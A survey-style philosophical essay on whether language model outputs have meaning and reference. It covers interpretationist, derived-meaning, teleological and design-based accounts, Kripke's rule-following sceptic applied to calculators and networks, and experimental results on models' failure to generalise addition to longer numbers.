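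SmartCredit may know nothing at all, so Cappelen and Dever again remove the human feature and consider the knowledge that interpreters can get from a system's outputs. "High risk" might apply to people who are likely to default, or to people for whom the network's internal sum passes a certain threshold. SmartCredit is sometimes wrong on the first interpretation but never on the second, so a principle that maximised truth would favour the second. But the bank wants to know about defaults and cares about the internal sum only as a guide to them, so its interests favour the first.

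However, a bank that adopted the threshold interpretation would also gain knowledge, and would gain more items of it, since no output would be false. The principle gives the expected answer only if some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge, and its worth depends on what interpreters want. An insurer might buy the same program and find that its outputs also predict car accidents. "High risk" might then have one content at the bank and another at the insurer, although the network and its training are identical. This is hard to accept for someone who thinks that history fixes content, but it is more plausible if outputs get their content partly from their use.

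The principle can help choose between interpretations of something that has content, but it cannot show that a thing has content, since interpreters can also gain knowledge from tree rings.

A remaining worry is that the method removes the feature that gives words their content. An intentionalist will say that a theory of meaning must include the speaker's intention, which is not just a human peculiarity like having vocal cords. Cappelen and Dever discuss a related problem in the 2024 paper, where Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, follows no conventions and belongs to no causal chain of uses, he answers that those are requirements for humans, and that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals.

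Alex is clearly wrong, and Cappelen and Dever explain why by comparing content to a recession. Creatures without banks or jobs could have a recession, because a change in how they barter might slow their economic growth. But a recession could not consist in all of them needing haircuts, because haircuts have nothing to do with what a recession is. Similarly, if content is truth conditions, whatever produces it must be able to explain why an output is true in some situations and false in others. Training on borrowers' records might explain this, but quartz crystals cannot.

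This rules out the rock but not SmartCredit. It doesn't persuade the intentionalist, because the two sides disagree about what kind of thing linguistic content is. Economists, by contrast, have a fairly settled idea of a recession apart from any particular banking system. The case for removing the intention is therefore strongest where other facts explain what the intention would have explained, as training perhaps does when it sets a standard for "high risk". It is weaker for a mental file, because the thinker's own view of what belongs together helped to explain why the file was about one person.

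### Alien content

In the book, Cappelen and Dever generalise human theories until they fit machines. In their 2024 paper, they consider the possibility that no generalisation will succeed. An AI system might have alien contents, which human languages can't express, or an alien metasemantics, meaning that its outputs get their content through mechanisms other than the human ones. Either could occur without the other.

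Cappelen and Dever imagine that average lifespans are falling in some community and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and it identifies a crucial factor. The examples it gives of this factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might turn out to be a familiar parasite, or it might be a cause that cuts across every category people have. Even then, the output would classify things, as a predicate does. In a more radical case, a map-making system keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing like reference or predication.

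Cappelen and Dever insist that a system which outputs "Lucie is high risk" does not thereby mean that Lucie is high risk. Inferring that it does requires a controversial theory of what gives outputs their meaning. The system could be using the English words to express a different content.

The content of SmartCredit's "high risk" label should be distinguished from the pattern the network uses to apply it. The network may recognise bad borrowers by a combination of features that no human could name. If training on defaulters fixes the label's content, "high risk" still means what the bank means by it, and only the method of recognition is strange. If content depends instead on which applicants the network actually groups together, the label expresses that unnamed category. The data-mining system is much more likely to have alien content, since it had no labelled examples and nobody told it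 what kind of factor to look for. Cappelen and Dever include credit evaluation among the tasks for which people need a system's contents to match their own, but the fact that SmartCredit's builders have this goal does not show that they have achieved it.

People might still communicate with a system that had alien contents, or at least do something similar. One strategy is to find a human content that corresponds to the alien one. Cappelen and Dever compare this to taking "Ouch!" as a report that the speaker is in pain. The exclamation expresses the pain and the report describes it, so their contents differ, but the match is close enough to be useful. If the content of SmartCredit's "high risk" were alien, a bank could likewise treat it as roughly equivalent to "likely to default".

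A second strategy is to adopt the alien content by introducing a new word, such as "gloobish". If people define it as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", they learn nothing beyond that definition. Cappelen and Dever compare this to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means, without knowing any Greek. They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and deference to the system to explain only how the word got that meaning. But it is unclear whether people can defer to a machine in this way, since deferring may involve regarding someone as knowing more about a subject, and the machine may know nothing.

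### From scores to sentences

Cappelen and Dever developed their account for classifiers and scoring systems, which have a few possible outputs that engineers chose in advance. A chatbot can output almost any sentence, and its training text contains "high risk" in discussions of loans, surgery, skiing and many other things. Nobody marks which of these uses are correct in pre-training, so the people who wrote the text must supply the standard of correct use that the marked records supplied for SmartCredit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the book alongside Mandelkern and Linzen for the view that models can refer by deferring to other speakers. Deference fits a chatbot better than SmartCredit, which has its own examples to fix the meaning of its label.

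A bank can also use a chatbot as a classifier. The bank's prompt might define "high risk" as "having at least a one in ten chance of default" and ask the model to classify each applicant. The definition then seems to settle what the label means, even if the model applies it badly. The account of files needs a similar change, as the example of the tenant Muhammad showed, because many of the things a chatbot names are introduced during the conversation.

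Predication is harder to transfer to chatbots. SmartCredit has a single task, so its designers can say what an output is for. A chatbot may output "Lucie is high risk" as an answer, as a line of dialogue in a story or as an example in a grammar exercise. The string's function is plausibly to classify an actual person only in the first case. A functional account would have to distinguish these uses, perhaps through the surrounding text, but pre-training rewards accurate prediction in all of them.

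The 2024 paper does discuss a text generator, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. It considers whether the conventions of English fix the meaning of GPT-3's sentences, as they do for people's, or whether GPT-3 has an alien metasemantics. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and Cappelen and Dever speculate that the archive's methods of extracting and storing text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". These methods certainly affected which sentences the network learned from. But to avoid the objection to the pet rock, a defender of this idea would have to explain how a procedure for storing web pages could make "snow is white" true in some situations and false in others. The people who wrote those pages were already using the sentence to talk about snow, so their usage is a much better candidate for what fixes its meaning.

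## Meaning derived from copying, function or design

When a chatbot outputs "snow is white", the sentence may be about snow because the people who wrote the model's training text used it to talk about snow. Its meaning would then be derived, as a photocopied letter has its meaning because of what somebody wrote in the original. But chatbots routinely output sentences that nobody has written before, so an account of this kind has to explain how meaning passes from old sentences to new ones.

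### Photocopiers and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning their outputs have must come from somewhere else.

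Lederman and Mahowald therefore distinguish basic from derived meaning. They stipulate that only agents with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning, as a biographer does when writing "Shakespeare". The name in a printed copy of the biography has derived meaning, because it refers to the poet only by virtue of what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a loose page blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the names on the copy still refer.

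The same explanation covers the words of a unigram model, but not its sentences. This very simple text generator picks single words at random, according to how often they occur in its training text. Lederman and Mahowald describe it as copying one word at a time, so its "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. Very occasionally it will output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge this sentence meaningless because the words came together only by luck. For a whole sentence to have derived meaning, the "glue" that binds its words must also come from the training text.

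They illustrate this with a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another drawn at random from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, the program might output "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever considered it, but it seems meaningful. The program takes "Plato" from its data and the structure from the input sentence, and it reliably preserves that structure.

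Grammatical structure alone is not enough, however. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical, but Lederman and Mahowald count it as meaningless. They propose that the glue is intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if somebody could understand an occurrence of it in line with the conventions of English. An intelligible string can still be meaningless on a particular occasion, for instance when the wind has blown it into the sand. What matters is whether the process that produced the string is causally sensitive to intelligibility, and they suggest a rough test:

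- If the training text were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
- If the training text were not intelligible, would the model reliably produce text that was not intelligible either?

Modern models seem to pass this test, since nearly everything they output is intelligible and a model trained on gibberish would output gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a chatbot's new sentences can have derived meaning. Factual errors do not count against this conclusion, because a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

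A photocopier may respond to features of the ink rather than to words as such, but it reliably produces words when given words. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's low-level mechanism doesn't matter either, as long as the whole process has the right sensitivity. This strengthens the reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from model tokens, since a model that reliably outputs real words has the right sensitivity however its text was split into tokens.

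The test is less helpful for identifying what inside a model provides the sensitivity. Stone and Stojnić think that the mental lexicon provides it in people, and that a network's learned connections can play a similar role. Lederman and Mahowald themselves consider the mechanism when they discuss a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. They doubt that its "Shakespeare wrote plays" is meaningful as a whole, because "Shakespeare" affected the choice of "plays" only through "wrote". But a system could use two preceding words, or ten, and it is hard to say how many it would need before its sentences began to mean something.

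### The same text in another language

Lederman and Mahowald define intelligibility relative to a language and choose English. A critic can question that choice using Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that there are infinitely many possible languages. If "intelligible" meant intelligible in some possible language, practically any string would qualify, including the one about fighter hair, and sensitivity to intelligibility would be trivial. If it means intelligible in English, the critic will ask what makes English the relevant language for a network that has only processed strings.

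Suppose the inhabitants of Twin Earth speak English*, which has the same spelling and grammar as English. Their "water" refers to XYZ, and their "Madrid" refers to a city on their own planet. If their history otherwise matched ours, they could have written the same texts. Two networks with the same starting values, one trained on their texts and the other on ours in the same order, would end up with the same internal values. Both would output "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and nothing inside either network would indicate which city the sentence was about.

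The example shows that a network's internal values do not determine content by themselves. Sensitivity to intelligibility does not determine it either, since the same strings are intelligible in both languages. But it does not follow that the outputs have no content, because the same reasoning would deny content to other things that have it. Two identical photocopiers, one on each planet, could make identical copies of identical letters, and each copy would still be about its own writer's city. Putnam's original speakers also match in everything internal, yet their words for water refer to different liquids.

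Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that history distinguishes the speakers only because they have concepts and intentions, which networks lack. That may be right, but it is the second premise of their main argument, and English* does not independently support it.

In a related example, Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would probably predict text in that language very well, so he doubts that learning to predict text is enough to give a network mental states about the world. A defender of derived meaning can agree, and can add that the model's outputs would be meaningless because its training text had no meaning for them to inherit.

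Inherited content can have odd consequences. Suppose somebody shipped the Twin Earth network to Earth, and a user here asked it for the capital of Spain. Her "Spain" refers to our Spain, but if the output's "Madrid" keeps the reference it had in the training text, it names a city on Twin Earth. The answer would then be either false or about the wrong Spain, though most people would probably prefer to call it true. A defender of inherited content could say that the names come to refer to our cities once enough people here use the network, much as "Turnip" came to refer to the hermit in Evans's village.

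### Marion Starlight

Copying can explain what a name refers to only if someone has already used the name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can also use new names, and they describe two tests. In the first, the model was instructed to pick a historical person and refer to that person by an unrelated, made-up name while giving only true facts. It was also told never to reveal who the person was, because the user would try to guess.

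OpenAI's GPT-4 chose "Marion Starlight". According to its output, Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But the model succeeds at the task only if nobody in its training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If nobody did, the name cannot have inherited that reference from the training text.

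The second test asks a model to make a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. Because the picture is new, nobody could have named its parts before. Lederman and Mahowald do not report an output for this test, but they consider it well within models' abilities, partly because researchers had already shown that models could draw with code and then refer to parts of the drawings.

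If the new names refer but models have no attitudes, someone else's attitudes must explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and raise an objection in each case.

| Whose attitudes might explain the new name | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate outputs during training | Models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text. |
| Developers | Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if new names referred only in the first team's model. |
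| The user who writes the prompt | A random generator might happen to produce the same prompt. The output would still seem to be about Robespierre. |
| Readers | A frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn from it, but it would not be using an English word. |

They regard the last option as the most promising, but they use the frog example to object to Cappelen and Dever's version of it. On that version, the right interpretation is the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

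The puzzle disappears if models have intentions, since a model could then introduce a name just as people do. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They mean this in the interpretationist's sense, on which a system has the attitudes that explain its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for the compromise that most outputs have derived meaning but the new names do not refer. This treats some apparently meaningful text as meaningless, but far less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye do.

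The evidence from "Marion Starlight" is weaker than it appears. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. He had published a long satirical poem attacking the monarchy, so the quoted facts may fit him about as well. If the model had settled on Robespierre, it should identify Starlight as Robespierre every time a user restarted the conversation from that point and asked. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just" instead, there would be little reason to think it had intended to refer to either man. Newer models that reason before answering might first write "Robespierre" in their reasoning. "Marion Starlight" could then inherit its reference from "Robespierre", much as a code name does when somebody has written down whose it is.

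Stone and Stojnić's account of how people coin words suggests a way to explain new names without appealing to intentions. They hold that people introduce words through conventional operations, which the language faculty carries out mechanically when speakers make suitable moves in a conversation. The sentence "Call the triangle in the corner Zib" is plausibly such a move. If it has its ordinary English meaning when a chatbot produces it, and English conventions let such a sentence introduce a name, then "Zib" may refer to the triangle even though the chatbot intended nothing.

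This explanation fits the picture better than it fits Marion Starlight, because the prompt for the first test forbids any sentence identifying whose name it is. Stone and Stojnić also describe coining as the work of a human language faculty, so they would need to identify something in a network that does the same job. An intentionalist will add that naming is an act that someone must perform. For example, an actor who says "I name this ship the *Aurora*" on stage follows the convention perfectly but does not name a ship.

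### Consumers of names

Grindrod asks whether models can have more than derived meaning, using words meaningfully in their own right even if they lack mental states. He thinks many philosophers have wrongly approached this question with theories of how mental states get their content. For example, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière require a system to have a function that concerns the world, and they suggest that training on human feedback can supply one. Grindrod finds it odd that this comparatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when pre-training produces most of its abilities. Theories of linguistic content require less of a speaker because they can rely on a language that already exists.

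One of the theories he applies comes from Evans's later work, *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that each name has a naming practice, which is a body of information, some of it possibly false, that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and interact with it, so they can add new information, while consumers only draw on what others have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still fully count as using it. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, because they have stored the information in naming practices and can rephrase or expand on it when asked, though unlike people they are never producers.

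Some of his evidence comes from studies in which earlier models, including BERT and GPT-2, sorted names into people, places and organisations. This evidence is quite weak, since a system can classify "Barbara" as a person's name without having any information about a particular Barbara. The detailed answers of recent chatbots are better evidence that these systems have stored the information a naming practice contains.

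Under Evans's own theory, models would not straightforwardly count as users of names. He rejected Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference, but he still required her to manifest an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which practice she was taking part in when several people had the same name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a possible substitute from Eliot Michaelson, who argues that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can help determine what a word referred to. The theory under which models count as meaningful users is therefore a revision of Evans's, and its plausibility depends partly on whether the substitute works.

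The picture of named shapes is also a problem for the claim that models are only consumers of names. If a chatbot draws a triangle and calls it "Zib", it has no earlier producers to rely on, so either "Zib" does not refer or the chatbot is itself a producer. A system that can pick out a user's aardvark in new photographs may be more than a consumer too. Evans expected producers to be able to recognise a name's bearer and to have interacted with it directly. The system has at least something like the first ability, though it may lack the direct interaction.

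### What words are for

Grindrod's other theory, Ruth Millikan's, puts even fewer conditions on the speaker's mind. She explains meaning through teleology, or what something is for. A word or grammatical form has a lineage, and people keep reproducing it partly because doing so has served both speakers and hearers. Millikan calls what it does for them its stabilizing function. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers beliefs. A sentence can have this function without performing it, as when nobody believes the speaker.

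A thing can have a function without having content, as a corkscrew does. Millikan illustrates what more is needed with the dance a bee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance works because its features correspond to where the nectar is, so it can be correct or incorrect. Similarly, a declarative sentence performs its function by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, which gives it truth conditions. These come from the history of its words and forms, so Millikan does not require each speaker to have a suitable intention.

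For Grindrod, an occurrence of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it was reproduced this time. The ant's trail is not meaningful because its shape is a coincidence. A language model's words are meaningful, he argues, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used a word, and those circumstances depended on the word's function. On this approach, the frog's croak does not have the meaning of the English word "rain" because it does not descend from that word.

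Grindrod thinks a bigram model fails because its analysis of how people use words is too shallow. He is stricter than Lederman and Mahowald, who allow that even a unigram model's "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. The accidental photocopy suggests that his condition may be too strict. The machine did not reproduce "Shakespeare" because of what the name is for, and it would have copied a coffee stain just as faithfully. One could reply that the name's function explains why the biographer wrote it, and so indirectly why it is on the copy. But the function also indirectly explains why "Shakespeare" is in the bigram model's training text.

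Grindrod acknowledges that functions explain a model's words differently from a person's. A person says "The bakery is closed" because such sentences usefully inform people, whereas the model's output depends on a massive analysis of past uses. In pre-training, the model learns from fiction and lies as well as sincere reports, and later it may learn to produce whatever raters like. Since people republish chatbot text and developers train new models on some of it, these sentences could eventually form a lineage that survives because it pleases readers, whether or not it informs them. On Millikan's theory, their function might then change, and perhaps their content too, although human use still accounts for most of a word's history.

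### Form letters, thermostats and chatbots

Computers produced meaningful text long before large language models. Stone and Stojnić mention form letters from banks, signs at railway stations and programs that turn weather simulations into written forecasts. They hold that such text gets its meaning transparently from the system's design. Engineers who build a weather program decide what it should report and how to express it, so that the words match the data. If the simulation predicts 40 millimetres of rain and the program outputs "heavy rain", someone has decided that it should use those words for that amount.

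Even here, the designers do not have every reference in mind. The people who wrote a bank's form letter have never met most of the customers it addresses as "you". Stone and Stojnić point out that a billboard reading "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers, with no computer involved.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this kind of explanation to chatbots. In one example, a father and son both called Samuel share an e-mail account, and their bank sends automated messages to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. What the customer meant when he entered his own name on the bank's form, together with the general purposes of the bank and its programmers, determines which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because its designers built it to do so. The article argues that ChatGPT's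 outputs can also be true because its programmers designed it to answer queries with true sentences.

The article prefers this explanation to Koch's, on which a model inherits the reference of names from its training text. It objects that ChatGPT treats that text only as data about sequences of words, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. It bases this partly on ChatGPT's own output about how it works. But a photocopier also copies text without processing its meaning, and its copies still inherit the meaning of the original. The article accepts that an accidental duplicate of a language model, never trained on anything people wrote, would not output truths. It therefore agrees with Koch that human texts are needed, but disagrees about how they contribute.

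Stone and Stojnić object that a chatbot's designers do not choose what it says. Unlike the engineers of a weather program, they wrote no rules linking its sentences to what those sentences convey. When ChatGPT output "those pieces" in the conversation with Amanda Guinzburg, it was apparently referring to her essays. But no designer had decided that it needed to mention the essays, or that "those pieces" would be a good way to do so.

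This objection is strong if designers must determine the content of each output. But they might instead have one general intention, that whatever the chatbot outputs should have its usual English meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar idea with the example of a very precise thermometer, which may display a temperature that nobody has thought about. Its maker's general intention seems to cover that reading. Lederman and Mahowald's objection about the two teams is not decisive against this idea, because the team that measures the probabilities of sentences presumably also wants the strings to be English.

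A general intention still needs a mechanism to carry it out. If the thermometer's maker had built a box that displayed random numbers, they would not have shown the temperature just because he intended them to. A chatbot's training on text people wrote is the main thing that connects its words to their English meanings, and its designers rely on that connection without having specified it.

Design can contribute more to meaning in some products than in others. Suppose a bank sets up a chatbot to report customers' account balances. If it outputs "Your balance is £310", the figure comes from the customer's record, and the bank has decided which record the program should consult. This output is close to a form letter, and the bank's purposes help to explain why "your" refers to that customer. But if the customer then asks the chatbot whether her novel is any good, nobody at the bank has arranged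 what its answer should be about.

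## Rule-following: whether past use fixes what a word means

If a chatbot's words get their meaning from how people used them before, then that past use must have given the words a definite meaning. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke describes a sceptic who denies that it did. The sceptic's main example is "plus", which seems as precise as any word in English, but his argument applies just as well to "green" or "capital". Kripke found both the argument and a solution to it in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, endorsed neither.

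### Plus and quus

Suppose Octavia has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because until now she has used "plus" and "+" for a different function, called "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum Octavia has done fits this function. She once answered 22 to 12 + 10, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. Addition and quus differ only when one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she has never dealt with such a case. If she meant quus all along and wants to go on using "plus" as before, she ought to say 5 when she meets one.

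The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 but disputes that Octavia's "+" stood for addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this is a question about language, not arithmetic. He also grants that she remembers her past perfectly, so he is asking what fact about her made it true that she meant addition, not how she can know what she meant. Quine had already argued that speakers' behaviour is compatible with several translations of their words, but Kripke's sceptic will accept any fact, including one about her private thoughts. The fact must single out addition and show why 125 is the answer she ought to give. If no fact does this, the meaning of "+" is indeterminate, not merely underdetermined by her past answers.

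Kripke himself calls the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild". But if it is false, something must make it false.

### What could make "plus" mean addition

Octavia may reply that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she has always *quounted*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and either had 57 marbles or more, in which case the result is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way.

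A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions, meaning how she would respond to questions, including those nobody has asked. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, Octavia was disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" before anyone asked her. This seems to show that she meant addition.

However, her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those. Her defender might say that she would give their sum if she had a long enough life and a large enough brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do then, and that she might go insane. Adding that she would carry out her intentions doesn't help, because the dispute is about what she intends by "plus".

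Simon Blackburn defends the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on the star Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Paul Boghossian's objection that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, but a person with a brain the size of the universe would not be much like Octavia. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she is therefore disposed to beat him now.

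Mistakes are a further problem. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function, and 28 is the right answer. Kripke adds that dispositions concern what people will say, whereas meaning concerns what they should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates such obligations. The man who forgets to carry is a difficulty either way, since any theory has to allow for speakers using words incorrectly.

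Kripke rejects the suggestion that Octavia meant addition because it is the simpler function. He replies that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact but doesn't determine what the fact is. If nothing in her life amounts to meaning one function or the other, there is no fact for the simpler hypothesis to describe.

One can also hold that Octavia's meaning addition is a primitive fact, which nothing more basic explains. Kripke allows that this view may be irrefutable, but calls it "desperate". The state of meaning addition would have to fit into a finite mind and settle the answer to infinitely many sums, most of which Octavia will never consider. She would also have to know about the state directly, though it has no distinctive feeling to recognise it by. These puzzles don't show that the state doesn't exist, and the other candidates have all failed more clearly.

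The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is to ask when people are entitled to say that Octavia means addition, rather than to keep looking for a fact about her. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and her mistakes look like slips in a familiar procedure. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way she does.

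This solution does not replace the missing fact with a fact about the community. A community's past use is also finite, so it too fits some version of quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics go further and argue that the solution undermines itself, because it relies on a rule for when to say that somebody means addition. If no facts settle what accords with a rule, they don't settle what accords with this rule either.

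### Calculators and malfunctions

Kripke denied that a machine could supply the missing fact, even though a calculator seems to add regardless of what anyone thinks. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, notes that Kripke hinted at an argument about computers in a footnote to the book and developed it in unpublished lectures. Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents Kripke's view that a machine malfunctions only relative to the function that people take it to compute. Suppose a calculator displays 5 in answer to 68 + 57. It has malfunctioned if its makers built it to add, but it is working properly if they built it to compute quus, in which case 125 would have been the malfunction.

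Taking the calculator apart would not settle whether it computes plus or quus. An engineer might find a damaged transistor that makes the display show 5 whenever an input is 57 or more. But with that transistor the circuit reliably computes quus, and calling the transistor damaged assumes that the machine was supposed to compute something else. Similarly, Feser argues that whether a computer's output is a malfunction depends on which program the computer is running, and that its physical behaviour fits more than one program.

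*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. If so, a similar account might be available for neural networks. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) sides with Kripke and argues that no physical thing follows a logical or mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone. This claim covers brains as well as calculators, and the article uses it against naturalistic accounts of mathematical knowledge in general.

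A language model is in the same position as the calculator. Its weights, the values that training adjusts, fix the probability of every next token. If the program always picks the most probable token, they also fix the output. Suppose the output for 68 + 57 is 5. The weights explain why it is 5, but they do not determine whether 5 is a failed attempt at addition or a correct value of quus. The training text supplies a standard of a sort, but it contains wrong sums as well as right ones, and no sum at all for most pairs of large numbers.

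In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) treat rules as models of consistencies in behaviour. This makes it easy to credit a network with a rule, but quus also models the consistencies in Octavia's behaviour.

Whether a model follows the rule for "plus" is a separate question from whether "plus" in its output means addition. A school textbook follows no rules, but a misprint in it such as "68 + 57 = 115" is still a false statement about addition. Conversely, if somebody pours 68 litres of water into an empty tank and then another 57, the tank will contain 125 litres, though nothing in it means addition. A model could therefore be bad at arithmetic and still output "plus" with its ordinary meaning.

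### Testing models on longer sums

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the sceptic's argument to how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that success on a finite set of examples never establishes that a model has acquired the rule behind them. They then test how far models can extend rules whose correct continuation is known.

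In one experiment, researchers further trained six small or medium-sized models on addition problems with numbers up to a maximum length. They then tested each model on new sums of the same length and on longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Labels such as 135M and 7B in the models' names give their approximate number of parameters (135 million and seven billion). The last column gives results for models that used a special number encoding, which supplied information about the digits.

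| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer, special encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 10.4% |
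| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

The special encoding helped much more when the numbers were only one or two digits longer than in training, with Qwen3-0.6B getting 73.4% of sums right. Another method marked each digit's position so that the model could line up the columns. This raised the model's score on numbers three or four digits longer to 34.2%, although it supplied no procedure for carrying.

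Barman and colleagues also used a simple statistical probe to try to recover the final digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state. When the model had ordinary training on addition, the probe succeeded only 12.7% of the time, little better than chance. After training with the special encoding, the model still failed at longer sums, even though the probe succeeded 84.8% of the time.

The researchers tested other fixes on a different task, judging whether every number in a sequence was positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to assume they all were and scan from left to right until it reached a counterexample. This improved its answers for short and moderate sequences, but not for long ones. Training smaller networks to write out each intermediate step also raised the length at which accuracy collapsed, but did not prevent the collapse.

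In another test, the researchers gave models a procedure for adding numbers column by column and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%. Even correct answers often didn't come from the written steps. When Qwen3-32B added 55,900 and 40,560, it gave the correct answer, 96,460, but its written steps led to 100,000. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. According to its main text, the model executed the procedure correctly for 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, but an appendix implies that it did so for none of them.

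The abstraction test used 214 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. A model had to express her income as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then use its own formula to work out the income of a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. The researchers also asked for the laboratory's income directly. They ran the test on ten models:

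- Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion
- Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion
- OLMo-2 with 32 billion
- SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when solving the new problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. These scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4% in a harder version, where the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%, although more than 85% of its formulas were still right. OLMo-2 got no answers right.

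Much of this fall probably came from difficulty with large numbers rather than with abstraction, since Qwen3-32B scored only 36.4% on the 13-digit problems when it solved them directly. The researchers also supplied the variables and told the models which quantity each one stood for, so the test did not show whether a model could decide for itself what to abstract from. They switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode in this test, and none of the models could use a calculator. The scores are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026, which can write and run a program to add two numbers.

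### Failure, success and the sceptic

Barman and colleagues write that the collapse on longer numbers is what the plus/quus problem predicts. But the sceptic makes no prediction about anybody's answers. If a model gave the right sum for every pair of numbers that anyone will ever type, he would still say, as he did about Octavia, that its answers also fit a function that departs from addition at numbers nobody will reach. His argument applies equally to a flawless adder, so a model's failures cannot support it. The failures also don't show that the model computed something like quus, since people also go wrong when they add 35-digit numbers in their heads.

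Someone who has learned column-by-column addition can usually add numbers one digit longer than any they have added before. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to get gradually worse as its memory or precision runs out. A sudden collapse just beyond the training range suggests that a model has learned something narrower. The experiments are therefore good evidence about these models' abilities, provided that we already know what addition is and have set the sceptic aside.

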